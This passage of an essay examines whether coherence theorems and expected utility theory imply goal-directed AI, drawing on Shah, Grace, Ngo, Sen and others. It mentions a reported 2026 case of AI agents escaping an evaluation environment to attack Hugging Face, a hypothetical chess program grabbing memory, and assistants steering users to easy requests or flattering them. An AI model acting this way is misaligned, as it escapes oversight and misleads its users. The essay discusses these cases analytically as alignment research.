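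Shah and Kosoy also disagreed about whether the ability to plan implies having goals. Shah gave the example of Google Maps, which finds good routes without pursuing a goal. Kosoy replied that Google Maps uses a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system must build its own model of the world. A sufficiently sophisticated model would imply that certain things, such as computing power, are useful for almost any goal. But a system can know this without acting on it, as Shah's well-informed twitching robot does, so Kosoy's reply holds only for systems that use their knowledge to bring something about.

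Shah also argues that the theorem itself can't be what makes AI dangerous. If the case for AI risk is sound, it should still hold in a world without chance, where an AI system can predict everything perfectly. But in that world, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require hardly anything beyond transitivity, and it would be strange if a system could threaten humanity just because it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

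Shah changed his mind because of how people build AI. When he wrote his post, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning, the kind that uses large neural networks, would lead to general AI. He later thought it had a better chance, and this made him more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, because he considered it likely, though not beyond reasonable doubt, that this kind of training would produce them.

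### Coherence as a force

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts the logic of Shah's argument but thinks people draw the wrong lesson from it. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that because utility maximisation is compatible with every behaviour, no behaviour has a probability of zero, but some may still be more likely than others. She also distinguishes behaviour that an observer can describe as coherent from behaviour that is coherent given the agent's actual preferences and beliefs.

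Grace imagines that the twitching creature, which she calls Alex, has preferences of its own. There is a utility function on which every twitch is right. But if Alex doesn't want that sequence of twitches, and has enough self-awareness and the means to change, it will start to behave differently, even though an outside observer would have found nothing wrong with its earlier behaviour.

Her more realistic example is Assistant-Bot, which shops on a user's behalf. It agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $1 a week more than the basic membership cost and can't go to the morning classes. Assistant-Bot may like agreeing to things, or may have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to have money,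 and weighs these two aims differently in each comparison, then it is giving away money for nothing and has a reason, by its own preferences, to stop.

Grace describes three ways this pressure could change a system. The agent might make itself more consistent, its designers or a selection process might do this instead, or more consistent competitors might displace it. She works out only the first in detail and expects the others to be similar. Selection during training is the most relevant kind of pressure for learned agents, because most of them can't rewrite their own preferences.

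Alex's twitching can also be coherent, so coherence alone doesn't explain why a more coherent agent should be more goal-directed. Grace thinks that an agent usually ends up with preferences close to those it started with. An agent that treats one red ball as worth anything between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a single rate, such as twelve. It probably won't start to crave a particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. An agent that has stopped working against itself also gets more done. A company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities will waste a lot of effort starting and cancelling projects, even if none of them tries to undermine the others.

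Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses and does not know how strong the force is. She notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is under no internal pressure to change, because its preferences are unusual but consistent. Its owner may still want to change it. If the owner wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have done worse than they could have.

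A commenter on her post suggested, as another limit, that a system might find a simple way to avoid one trap. Assistant-Bot, for example, could learn never to accept a discount after an upgrade. It would then stop losing money at the gym and would no longer be under pressure to make its priorities consistent, so it might make the same mistake when buying a phone contract.

### Replies from Ngo and Shah

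In the comments on Grace's post, Richard Ngo objects that nobody has explained what it would mean for a real agent to have coherent or incoherent internal preferences. Grace suggests that something in an agent may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo points out that this again defines preferences by behaviour, which she was trying to avoid.

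Ngo compares utility to the health points of game characters. A character dies when its points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about the value of having more of them. Real people can also die from too much damage, but it doesn't follow that each person has a number of health points inside them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that theorems about health points would be a great help to doctors deciding whom to treat first, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that they might be useful for that. But he argued that an engineer who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism, and he thinks researchers make a similar mistake when they use utilities to reason about the design of AI.

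Grace's essay contains a partial answer. She describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy where they are, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the difference between the couples affects what will happen later. The example makes it plausible that an AI system can contain a conflict that doesn't yet show in its behaviour, but it gives no way to recognise one in a neural network.

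Ngo's objection is weaker against the selection argument, which requires only behaviour and a score. In a discussion of chess programs under Shah's post, one participant observed that these programs had become superhuman without ever shutting down other software to free up memory. Another described how a program that searches through future moves might learn to do so. If its search used up the computer's memory, the operating system might close other programs. The chess program could then search deeper and win more games, so training would reinforce filling up the memory early. The program in this hypothetical case would have no concept of other software, let alone a preference for getting rid of it.

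In his reply to Grace, Shah agreed that her argument works if an agent cares about things and those things are reasonably simple. He objected to the earlier step from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about something". He thought it plausible that an expert system, a program that applies a large set of rules taken from human specialists, could be superintelligent without caring about anything. He also questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

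Grace then distinguished weak goals from strong ones. An agent that twitches because of flickering, conflicting urges has weak goals, and it might come to pursue some of them systematically. Shah agreed that the argument makes sense for this change. Both also agreed that the force probably doesn't act on systems with no goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is in other systems. Most of their disagreement was therefore about where the argument starts.

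When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the prospects for advanced AI in 2021, Ngo proposed discussing what Yudkowsky meant by utility functions and the intuitions behind them. They also debated what the theory had predicted in advance. It is fair to ask for such predictions, since a function like Shah's predicts nothing new. The fact that animals rarely run in circles until they starve is not enough either, because people knew this long before anyone wrote down the axioms. It would be more convincing to find a circle of trades that an untrained system often follows, predict that it will become rarer when training penalises losses, and then check whether the trained system also avoids circles that never came up in training.

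### The exchange of 2026

In 2026 the dispute resumed in the comments on Shah's post. One commenter restated the selection argument and asked whether Shah had missed the point. An agent could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but the commenter thought that reinforcement learning "would crush out" such a preference, as it would a desire to waste energy by running in circles.

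The commenter cited that year's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, a swarm of AI agents coordinated the attack during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI. The commenter argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to break out of their test environment. The attack is good evidence that trained agents can pursue a result through many steps, but weaker evidence that they rank results consistently, because an agent can be effective in one evaluation and still make conflicting choices elsewhere.

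Another commenter replied that the argument needs two parts: a reason to think that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and the claim that a highly competent agent which cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Shah's point was that the first part is necessary, because an agent might instead want to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment. The commenter thought that training could supply that reason. Developers already reward language models for reaching answers that a program can verify, which encourages the models to care about outcomes. The commenter strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but does not think anyone has proved that they must.

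A larger version of the delivery robot's task shows how much training can settle. Suppose there are ten routes and a dispatcher chooses which one the robot takes. At the end of each route, the robot either delivers the parcel or brings it back, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. If it cares only about where the parcel ends up, and isn't indifferent, only two policies can be optimal: always deliver and always bring it back. If we instead gave each of the 20 possible histories a random utility, all 1,024 policies would be equally likely to be optimal, so the chance that one of those two is optimal would be 1 in 512.

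Training that rewards deliveries on all ten routes leaves a single policy with the highest score. The first commenter is right to that extent, since training rules out almost all the behaviour that arbitrary preferences over histories could produce. But if three routes are closed during training, as the tunnel was in the smaller version of the task, eight policies share the highest score. Just one of the eight fits a robot that cares only about where the parcel ends up. If we think the robot is like this, we must predict that it will deliver on all three routes when they open.

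Even if no routes are closed, the final policy fits both a robot that wants parcels delivered and one that wants to perform exactly these actions on exactly these routes. The two robots would behave differently only if something new happened, such as an eleventh route opening. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) offers one way to choose between such descriptions, by calling a system goal-directed if modelling it as an expected utility maximiser is the best way to predict it.

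### The claim as a conditional

The selection argument therefore supports a conditional claim. The premises marked E are empirical, and each could be false of a given system.

If:

- **E1.** the training process graded the system on certain results, such as whether a parcel arrived;
- **E2.** inconsistent choices among those results lowered its score in situations that came up during training;
- **E3.** the process was strong and general enough to remove inconsistencies that a cheap alternative would beat, and did more than patch individual cases; and
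- **E4.** the system's choices in new situations depend on the same results that training graded,

then, other things being equal, people will be unable to predict inconsistencies in how it chooses among those results.

To refute the conditional, an observer would have to find a system that meets all four premises and correctly predict a circle of choices it will follow. The conditional implies nothing about a system that fails any of the premises. For example, a language model trained only to predict text does not meet premise E1, though further training that rewards it for completing tasks could change this.

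## The view that the claim is wrong as a description and as a standard

According to the selection argument, heavily optimised systems will rank results consistently. Other critics think that a single ranking is a poor model of how agents act and a poor guide to how they should act. As Holmstrom points out, the theory is used both to describe people as maximising utility most of the time and to class behaviour that doesn't fit as irrational. The two claims need separate arguments, because a standard can be right even if people often fail to meet it, as they do in arithmetic.

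### Sen on commitment

The economist Amartya Sen is the best-known critic of the descriptive claim. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) begins with Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. Edgeworth didn't believe this of the people around him, and Sen asks why economists kept building models on it.

One reason is that self-interest can be made true by definition. Some economists infer people's preferences from their choices alone, then treat the resulting utility as a measure of the chooser's own interests. An egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant then all count as pursuing their own interests, as long as their choices are consistent. Sen calls this "definitional egoism".

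Sen separates two motives that this definition treats as one. Someone who feels sick when she hears about torture, and tries to stop it, acts from sympathy, and stopping it makes her feel better too. If the news doesn't affect how she feels, but she thinks torture is wrong and gives up her weekends to campaign against it, expecting to be worse off than if she had stayed at home, she acts from commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, considers sympathy the smaller threat to orthodox theory, and thinks this is why commitment interests Sen more.

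Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy protests that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. Sen argues that the first boy would have been content if he would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought it wrong to grab the large one. Peacock also discusses Geoffrey Brennan's doubt that the example shows commitment.

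Commitment is a good objection to the claim that people always do what they think is best for themselves, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that some utility function fits their choices. Sen agrees with the economist Paul Samuelson that the weaker claim has some meaning, because people's choices might turn out to be inconsistent. He credits the requirement of consistency with "surprising cutting power". But he thinks the claim is hard to test, because people like variety and, as Caldwell also noted, their tastes may change. Sen suspected that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it patently false.

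Sen's deeper complaint is that economists use one ranking to represent too many things: a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and what she actually does. He says that someone who has no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". A ranking fitted to an AI system's choices has a similar limitation. Suppose an assistant admits a mistake to its user. The admission ranks high whether training made the assistant honest or taught it that users catch most mistakes anyway. We therefore can't tell from the ranking what the assistant will do when nobody could catch the mistake.

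### Whether choices alone can be inconsistent

Sen later went further in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), which argues that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

Suppose a guest at a party can take a small or a medium slice of cake, and takes the small one. At another party there is also a large slice, and he takes the medium one. If he would have refused to swap either time, he fails the test for revealed preferences, so no ranking of the three slices fits his choices. But he may be following a sensible rule: never take the largest slice on offer. The same choices would not have made sense if he had wanted as much cake as possible.

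In the case of the man who chose stew on cold days and salad on hot ones, the observer didn't know about the weather. Here the observer can see everything on the table and still doesn't know what the guest wants. Repetition won't help by itself, because an experimenter may confirm the same pattern in an AI system a thousand times without learning whether it is a mistake.

An observer can learn more if she first guesses the guest's aim. If the guest is being polite, he should take the large slice once the host says that nobody else wants any. If he takes the medium slice again, politeness was the wrong guess. Sen's argument therefore shows that a test of consistency needs a hypothesis about aims, but not that such a test is impossible. A defender of utility theory might instead treat "the largest slice on the plate" as a separate outcome, but would then need to say how finely the theory may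 divide outcomes.

### What a single scale leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, bring the descriptive objection to AI research. Many methods for teaching AI systems what people want assume that people approximately maximise a utility function. The usual model, called Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes by making the probability of a choice c depend on its expected utility:

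P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If one option is worth 1 and the other 0, she picks the better one half the time when β is 0, about 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when β is 5.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real mistakes aren't random in this way. People misjudge small probabilities, for example, and choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The model also needs an assumption about which way the mistakes run. Reversing the signs of β and every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so someone who usually picks what she wants looks just like someone who usually picks what she doesn't want. The model excludes the second possibility only by requiring that β is never negative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who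 found that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out such possibilities.

Their more basic objection is that preferences leave out meaning. A preference only ranks one option above another, while people act on reasons that use richer concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health. Suppose two people compare two answers from an AI assistant and prefer the same one, the first person because it is honest and the second because it is short. Their identical rankings don't show that they will disagree when the assistant produces a short lie.

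Sometimes these values can't be put on one scale. The authors imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra £100 for moving would lead her to move, but it may well not. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would assign each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The authors also cite experimental evidence that people have gaps like this in their preferences.

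They propose a model with three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately. She then weighs the values against each other where she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides using whatever ranking she has. When she buys groceries, she can easily trade quality against cost, so a utility function may describe her well. When she thinks about emigrating, she may be unable to rank all the options, but she still has to decide.

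Most of this evidence is about people, and a trained system needn't resemble them. Training that scores every result with a single number could produce a system that trades everything off at fixed rates, even if no person does. The evidence matters more for language models, which learn from text where people explain their choices in terms of honesty and freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such models may learn roughly what these concepts mean, but would be poor models of human decisions on their own.

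### A norm that nobody could break

None of this shows that agents shouldn't maximise utility. The descriptive failure would matter more if the standard came from a description of people. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) argues that in AI it does, because researchers want machines that reason as people do and so base their standard of rational behaviour on an account of how people reason. But many supporters of expected utility theory defend it with arguments about consistency and avoidable losses, which do not depend on anyone obeying the axioms.

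Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue separately against the standard. They deny that a rational agent must be able to compare every pair of options, a dispute that depends partly on whether being unable to compare some options exposes the agent to losses. They also argue that the standard is too demanding. For many utility functions, finding choices that obey the axioms would take an impractical amount of computation, so an agent with limited time may satisfy its own preferences better if it doesn't try to obey them.

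Some critics see a deeper problem in that expected utility theory doesn't cover which ends are worth pursuing. We can use it to work out how to get what we prefer, but not why we should value animal lives or when we may give up equality for efficiency. An essay on Sen in The New York Review of Books makes the complaint more bluntly, saying that some "transparently crazy behavior" counts as rational when economists define rationality narrowly.

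If the theory leaves open both what counts as an outcome and what an agent may value, telling an agent to maximise some utility function is pointless, because every policy already maximises one. Sen writes that, under the economist's definitions, "you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility", except through inconsistency. Shah's construction removes that exception by supplying a utility function for every policy.

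A norm guides people by separating the acts that comply with it from those that don't, as "Drive on the left" does. "Drive on whichever side you drive on" gives a driver no guidance, because driving on either side complies with it. The same problem arises for the delivery robot when its utility function can depend on whole histories. All eight of its policies maximise some utility function, so the instruction to have such a policy gives it no reason to pick one over another.

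This argument works only against the weaker version of the norm, which requires an agent to maximise some utility function but doesn't specify which. Under the stronger version, if the robot already has a utility function that counts deliveries, it should deliver, and turning back at the tunnel is a mistake. But that function doesn't come from the theory. Even the weaker version gives some guidance if we describe outcomes coarsely. The man with circular preferences about howling, reading and sleeping has to give up one of those preferences, though the theory doesn't determine which.

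### Limiting ends or leaving them open

The critics conclude that the standard faces a dilemma like Piper's. If we let an agent value anything, described in as much detail as we like, the theory forbids nothing. If we rule out some ends as unreasonable, we need an account of what makes an end reasonable, and the axioms don't contain one.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, would limit the ends an agent may pursue. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of building machines to pursue fixed objectives that people specify. Such objectives are hard to state without unintended results, as in the story of King Midas. Russell wants machines to remain uncertain about what people want and to try to find out. Wright and Sparks object that people may want pointless or harmful things. They want machines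 to reason about which ends are good, and they would deny that a machine is really intelligent if it doesn't do what there is good reason to do.

That last claim won't help predict what training produces. If a system designs an effective poison for no good reason, we may refuse to call it intelligent, but the poison is just as effective. The proposal also needs the account of good reasons that the dilemma requires. And if rationality includes having good ends, it becomes hard to say that someone acted rationally but wickedly. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* makes this objection to any view that equates rationality with maximising utility. The objection applies to Wright and Sparks, but not to the version with unrestricted ends, on which a poisoner may maximise utility.

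We can escape Piper's dilemma by limiting how finely we describe outcomes and leaving the ends open, but this works better for a description than for a standard. An observer predicting what the delivery robot will do can look only at where the parcel ends up, and drop that description if it predicts badly. Someone who calls the robot irrational for delivering from the bridge and turning back at the tunnel has to explain why it ought not to care which route it took. That explanation seems to require a view about what is worth caring about.

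### Standards fitted to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that suit what an AI system is for. They think developers already do this to some extent in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where raters compare a language model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer the raters favoured. Developers typically ask whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so the raters judge how good it is as an assistant's answer, though developers often describe the process as matching people's preferences. Such judgements can differ from preferences, since someone might judge a refusal to be correct and still wish the assistant had done what she asked.

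The authors suggest judging a general-purpose assistant by the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what its user wants, and it leaves hard choices between incomparable options to her. It may put her lasting values ahead of a passing request, and it might refuse to harm other people for her. The authors want everyone with a stake in such standards to negotiate them, because people disagree about what an assistant should do.

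These standards are easy to break, unlike the instruction to maximise some utility function. For example, an assistant breaks one if it pretends to know which country its user should live in. The standards are less useful for predicting what a trained system will do, since developers may aim for a good assistant and get something else.

The authors explain one way this could happen using utility maximisation itself. Suppose a system's reward depends on the state s and on a context c, such as the user's current request, and the system cares about the total over time:

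U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

If an easy request yields 1 and a hard one 0.2, ten easy requests yield 10 and ten hard ones only 2. Even if the system does its best on every request, it has a reason to steer the user towards easy ones. To avoid this, the authors suggest giving a system complete preferences among histories with the same schedule of contexts, and none between histories whose schedules differ. They admit that it is unclear how to build this at scale. Their warning about steering is a real prediction because they specify what the system adds up. It is compatible with their criticism that saying only that a system maximises utility tells us very little.

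### Practices in place of goals

Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality*, published in the online AI magazine The Gradient in February 2026, rejects final goals. It argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. Grietzer thinks people direct their actions by practices, such as mathematics or friendship. A practice includes certain kinds of action and standards for judging them. In a healthy practice, actions that meet the standards tend to lead to more such actions.

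The main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who writes that the best mathematics is part of a larger story and leads to more good mathematics. On Grietzer's account, a mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it excellently, and wouldn't use just any means that worked. The general formula is "promote x x-ingly". Usually, the mathematics that would do the most for the future of mathematics is also roughly the most excellent mathematics available. Grietzer mentions an exception in which a billionaire promises to give $100 billion to mathematical research if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand.

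Grietzer extends the idea to virtues such as honesty and kindness, and this part of the essay includes a decision rule. The value of an action a is the sum of two terms:

V(a) = f(how honest a is) + g(how honest the agent's later actions will be, given a)

Both terms are bounded, and g has the narrower range. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3. A frank answer scores 9 on f and 1 on g, for a total of 10. A slightly evasive answer that makes the agent much more honest later might score 8 + 3 = 11, so the agent gives that one. A serious lie that scores 1 on f can never total more than 4, however much honesty it would lead to later. An agent that cared only about its total lifetime honesty would tell the lie if it led to enough honesty later.

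Grietzer concedes in the essay's notes that any policy can be rewritten as a utility function, and that expected utility theory can describe agents who follow practices, though with an unnatural-looking function. So the claim that rational agents have no goals must be about how they deliberate. Grietzer uses "consequentialist" to mean, roughly, an agent that judges how the world goes with little regard to whether it performed a particular action itself. We could look for evidence of whether a system deliberates this way by offering it two ways to get the same result, one of which requires it to lie.

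Grietzer also predicts that practices will survive training better than goals. An honest action that succeeds makes further honest actions more likely, whereas an agent that acts dishonestly to promote honesty may strengthen its habit of lying. This is plausible, but it depends on whether developers can rate honesty well enough for training to generalise, and on whether a system can keep improving without becoming less honest. Grietzer lists both conditions but reports no experiments on either.

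### Whether a richer utility function answers the critics

Defenders can reply that commitments and practices are also things an agent may value, and so belong in its utility function. For example, suppose the first boy values the large apple at 10 and the small one at 6, but loses 5 if he takes the large one for himself. Taking the large apple is then worth only 5 to him, so he would take the small one. If the other boy had followed the same rule, the first would have received the large apple without losing the 5, for a total of 10. He got 6 instead, which explains why he is angry.

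This explanation has content. If the boy simply liked small apples, he would still have chosen the small one, but he would have been pleased with it. The richer function also predicts that he would accept the large apple if someone gave it to him. The explanation becomes empty only if we add a new term whenever he surprises us, like choosing a new k for each observation in Simon's equation. Grietzer's rule likewise has content because it forbids serious lies once we have fixed the two terms and a way to rate honesty. But the general claim that some utility function exists makes no such predictions, so a defender who falls back on it has conceded the charge of emptiness.

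A richer function also doesn't answer all of the critics' objections. The boy's 10 and 6 measure how much he would enjoy the apples, while the 5 measures how strongly he objects to being greedy, and Sen objected to treating such different things as the same. Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, shares much of this worry and rejects the theory of revealed preference. But Sen wants several notions of preference, and Hausman thinks it better to keep one and study the many factors that determine it. The boy could then have one final ranking even though not everything behind it was a kind of enjoyment. This doesn't help with the woman who is thinking of emigrating, because she may have no fixed rate at which she would trade freedom for security.

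Defenders of the normative claim have a simpler reply: the theory is meant to leave ends open. Logic doesn't determine which premises we should believe, and nobody counts this as a defect, so a theory of consistent preference may likewise leave ends to ethics. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the theory is incomplete, provided that the theory rules out some combinations of preferences, as logic rules out believing a contradiction. With outcomes as fine-grained as Shah's, it rules out none. Even with coarser outcomes, an assistant that always ranks flattering its user above telling her the truth can meet the standard, so a developer who wants it to be honest has to get that requirement from somewhere else.

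## What may count as an outcome

The axioms of expected utility theory rule out patterns of choice only once the list of outcomes is fixed. Preferences that are circular on one list may be consistent on a longer one.

John Broome gives the example of a traveller called Maurice, who chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He chooses staying at home over Rome because cities bore him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. No ranking of the three options fits these choices.

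The circle disappears if we split one of the outcomes in two, as Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Staying at home having turned down Rome is pleasant, while staying at home having turned down the mountains is cowardly. Maurice can then rank four outcomes:

home, having turned down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having turned down the mountains

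If we give these outcomes utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, he maximises utility every time.

Maurice's explanation makes sense, but splitting outcomes works just as well when the explanation is terrible. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too. We can remove any circle of preferences this way, so transitivity excludes nothing if we may split outcomes whenever we like.

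### Preferences that no choice can reveal

The philosopher James Dreier argued in 1996 that if we divide outcomes this finely, nobody's behaviour can reveal intransitive preferences. Suppose we describe each of Maurice's outcomes by both what he chose and what he turned down. His three options then produce six outcomes, which make 15 pairs. He can actually face only three of these pairs:

- home having turned down Rome, or Rome having turned down home;
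- Rome having turned down mountaineering, or mountaineering having turned down Rome; and
- mountaineering having turned down home, or home having turned down mountaineering.

He can never face a choice between mountaineering and staying at home having turned down Rome, because if mountaineering is on offer and he stays at home, he has turned down mountaineering instead. The three pairs of outcomes he can choose between have no outcome in common, and transitivity only connects comparisons that share an outcome. So each of the 2³ = 8 ways he could choose fits some ranking of the six outcomes. With only three outcomes, two of the eight would have been circular.

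Dreier also points out that the choices happen at different times, so the trip to Rome that Maurice turns down in March is not exactly the one he accepts in May. An observer therefore can't prove that his preferences are circular, even if she describes the outcomes without mentioning what he turned down.

Dreier still thinks that transitivity constrains people, because they can have preferences between outcomes they could never choose between. If Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, he must also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can imagine the comparison and tell us whether he does. If he doesn't, his preferences are intransitive. He is also irrational if he hadn't noticed that his choices form a circle, or doesn't care what he turned down.

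Mamou objects that people whose preferences seem reasonable can fail this test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to home, and she loves Rome even more than skiing. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Nothing suggests that she would ever prefer home to mountaineering. Dreier could reply that in her case we should split the outcome of going to Rome, so she only needs to prefer Rome without homesickness to home. Mamou thinks people would then have to check a great many comparisons they will never face before they could call themselves rational.

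Filipović worries, conversely, that the test is too easy. Herb might sincerely prefer Fiat shares beside Renault to Volkswagen shares, and make every other comparison that transitivity requires. He would pass the test, though his reasons for choosing shares would be no better than before.

The test is also hard to apply to trained systems. We can't ask a delivery robot about a choice it will never face, and although we can ask a language model, its answer is just more behaviour and may have little to do with how it chooses when the options are real.

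### Differences that justify a preference

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues for the stronger conclusion that nobody can consistently be a moderate Humean. A moderate Humean thinks that no preference is irrational on its own, but that some combinations of preferences are. An extreme Humean thinks that no preferences are ever irrational, even in combination.

Broome's reason is that transitivity doesn't constrain preferences unless something limits how we split outcomes. He suggests two limits, which have the same effect. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a "justifier". The other is to split outcomes as finely as we like, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ by a justifier.

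If it really is cowardly to turn down the mountains, Maurice has a justifier and his preferences are consistent. Herb has none, because the shares on offer beside Fiat don't affect Fiat's return. He must therefore value Fiat equally in both cases, at some number f. His choices then require

f > u(Renault) > u(Volkswagen) > f,

which is impossible.

But this remedy restricts ends. It forbids Herb to prefer Fiat beside Renault over Fiat beside Volkswagen, which is a single preference, not a combination of preferences. A moderate Humean can't accept that, because she thinks reason never condemns a preference by itself. Calling the restriction a rule about descriptions doesn't avoid the problem, because if we count two things as the same outcome, we assume that the agent doesn't care which it gets. So any limit on how finely we describe outcomes also limits ends, though it may do so only mildly.

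Broome's remedy also needs an account of which differences are justifiers. He ties them to whether an outcome is better or worse, but this doesn't settle every case. In Filipović's variation, Maurice knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after turning down a chance to climb one. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't. If it isn't, the rule ignores something Maurice cares about, and it is hard to see why he should obey it.

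Mamou tries to save the moderate view by giving the two jobs to different theories. Decision theory assumes that the list of outcomes already includes everything relevant to the agent, and a different theory should determine whether the list is legitimate. Filipović replies that this doesn't help with Herb, to whom the other shares on offer are very relevant. He suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some areas of life. It might apply to choosing investments but not to choosing holidays on which one might look like a coward. This is a big concession for a universal theory of rationality. It is a much smaller one if we only want to predict behaviour, since we have to say in advance where we expect an agent to be consistent anyway.

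### States or histories

Richard Ngo raises the same problem for agents that act over time. He imagines an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go from there to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It ends up where it started with $150 less. Its preferences are circular if they are about states, but if they are about histories, it may just prefer this round trip to anything else it could have done.

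Ngo argues that neither option gives us a useful theory. If we allow only preferences about states, we rule out some sensible aims. Suppose an author wants to write a book that somebody reads every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Ngo thinks almost everyone has some preferences of this kind, since people often care about following moral rules as well as about how things end up.

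If we allow preferences about histories, we can use Shah's construction to rationalise anything the agent does.

Even preferences about states may not rule out any behaviour. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, it is strictly in a new state, because it is older, it remembers the journey, and the sun has moved. Similarly, we would normally call someone inconsistent if she refused an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later. To do so, we have to ignore the fact that the second offer leaves her with both an ice cream and a memory of having refused one, which the first offer couldn't have done. But we can't ignore every difference in memory, because what an agent has learned can be extremely valuable to it.

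Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and use Shah's looser notion of goal-directedness instead. His argument shows that the theorems don't determine what counts as an outcome, but not that every way of grouping states or histories will predict badly. The choice of outcomes also affects whether the theory predicts power-seeking.

One commenter on Shah's post suggested a restriction that falls between the two. The agent may care about the past, but the value of being somewhere must be proportional to the time it spends there. If a day in each city is worth a, b and c, the agent maximises

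U = a·(days in San Francisco) + b·(days in San Jose) + c·(days in Berkeley) − fares.

An agent with this utility function won't keep travelling in a circle, because it does better by going to its favourite city and staying there, or by staying where it is if it likes all three equally. But if a city's value can depend on the date in any way, we can make each city worth an extra $100 on exactly the days when the agent is there, and the circle becomes optimal again.

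The restriction handles the timeless book poorly. A book with readers in 999 years out of a thousand would be worth 99.9 per cent as much as one with readers every year, even though its author would have failed to write a timeless one. Shah replied to the commenter that any such restriction comes from an intuition about what AI systems will value, not from the theorems. He also doubted that preferences about states would be enough, unless the states were very coarse and recorded only features that people care about.

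### Grouping histories by what selection can detect

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, proposed grouping histories without relying on human judgement. Under his proposal, two histories count as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish them. He notes that decision theorists often use coarse outcomes of this sort.

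An agent might twitch in some random sequence. The exact sequence is unlikely to matter to any company, training algorithm or process of natural selection, so it belongs to the same outcome as many others. A utility function over Dai's outcomes therefore can't rank it above all other sequences. It can still be optimal if the agent is indifferent, but indifference explains the other sequences equally well.

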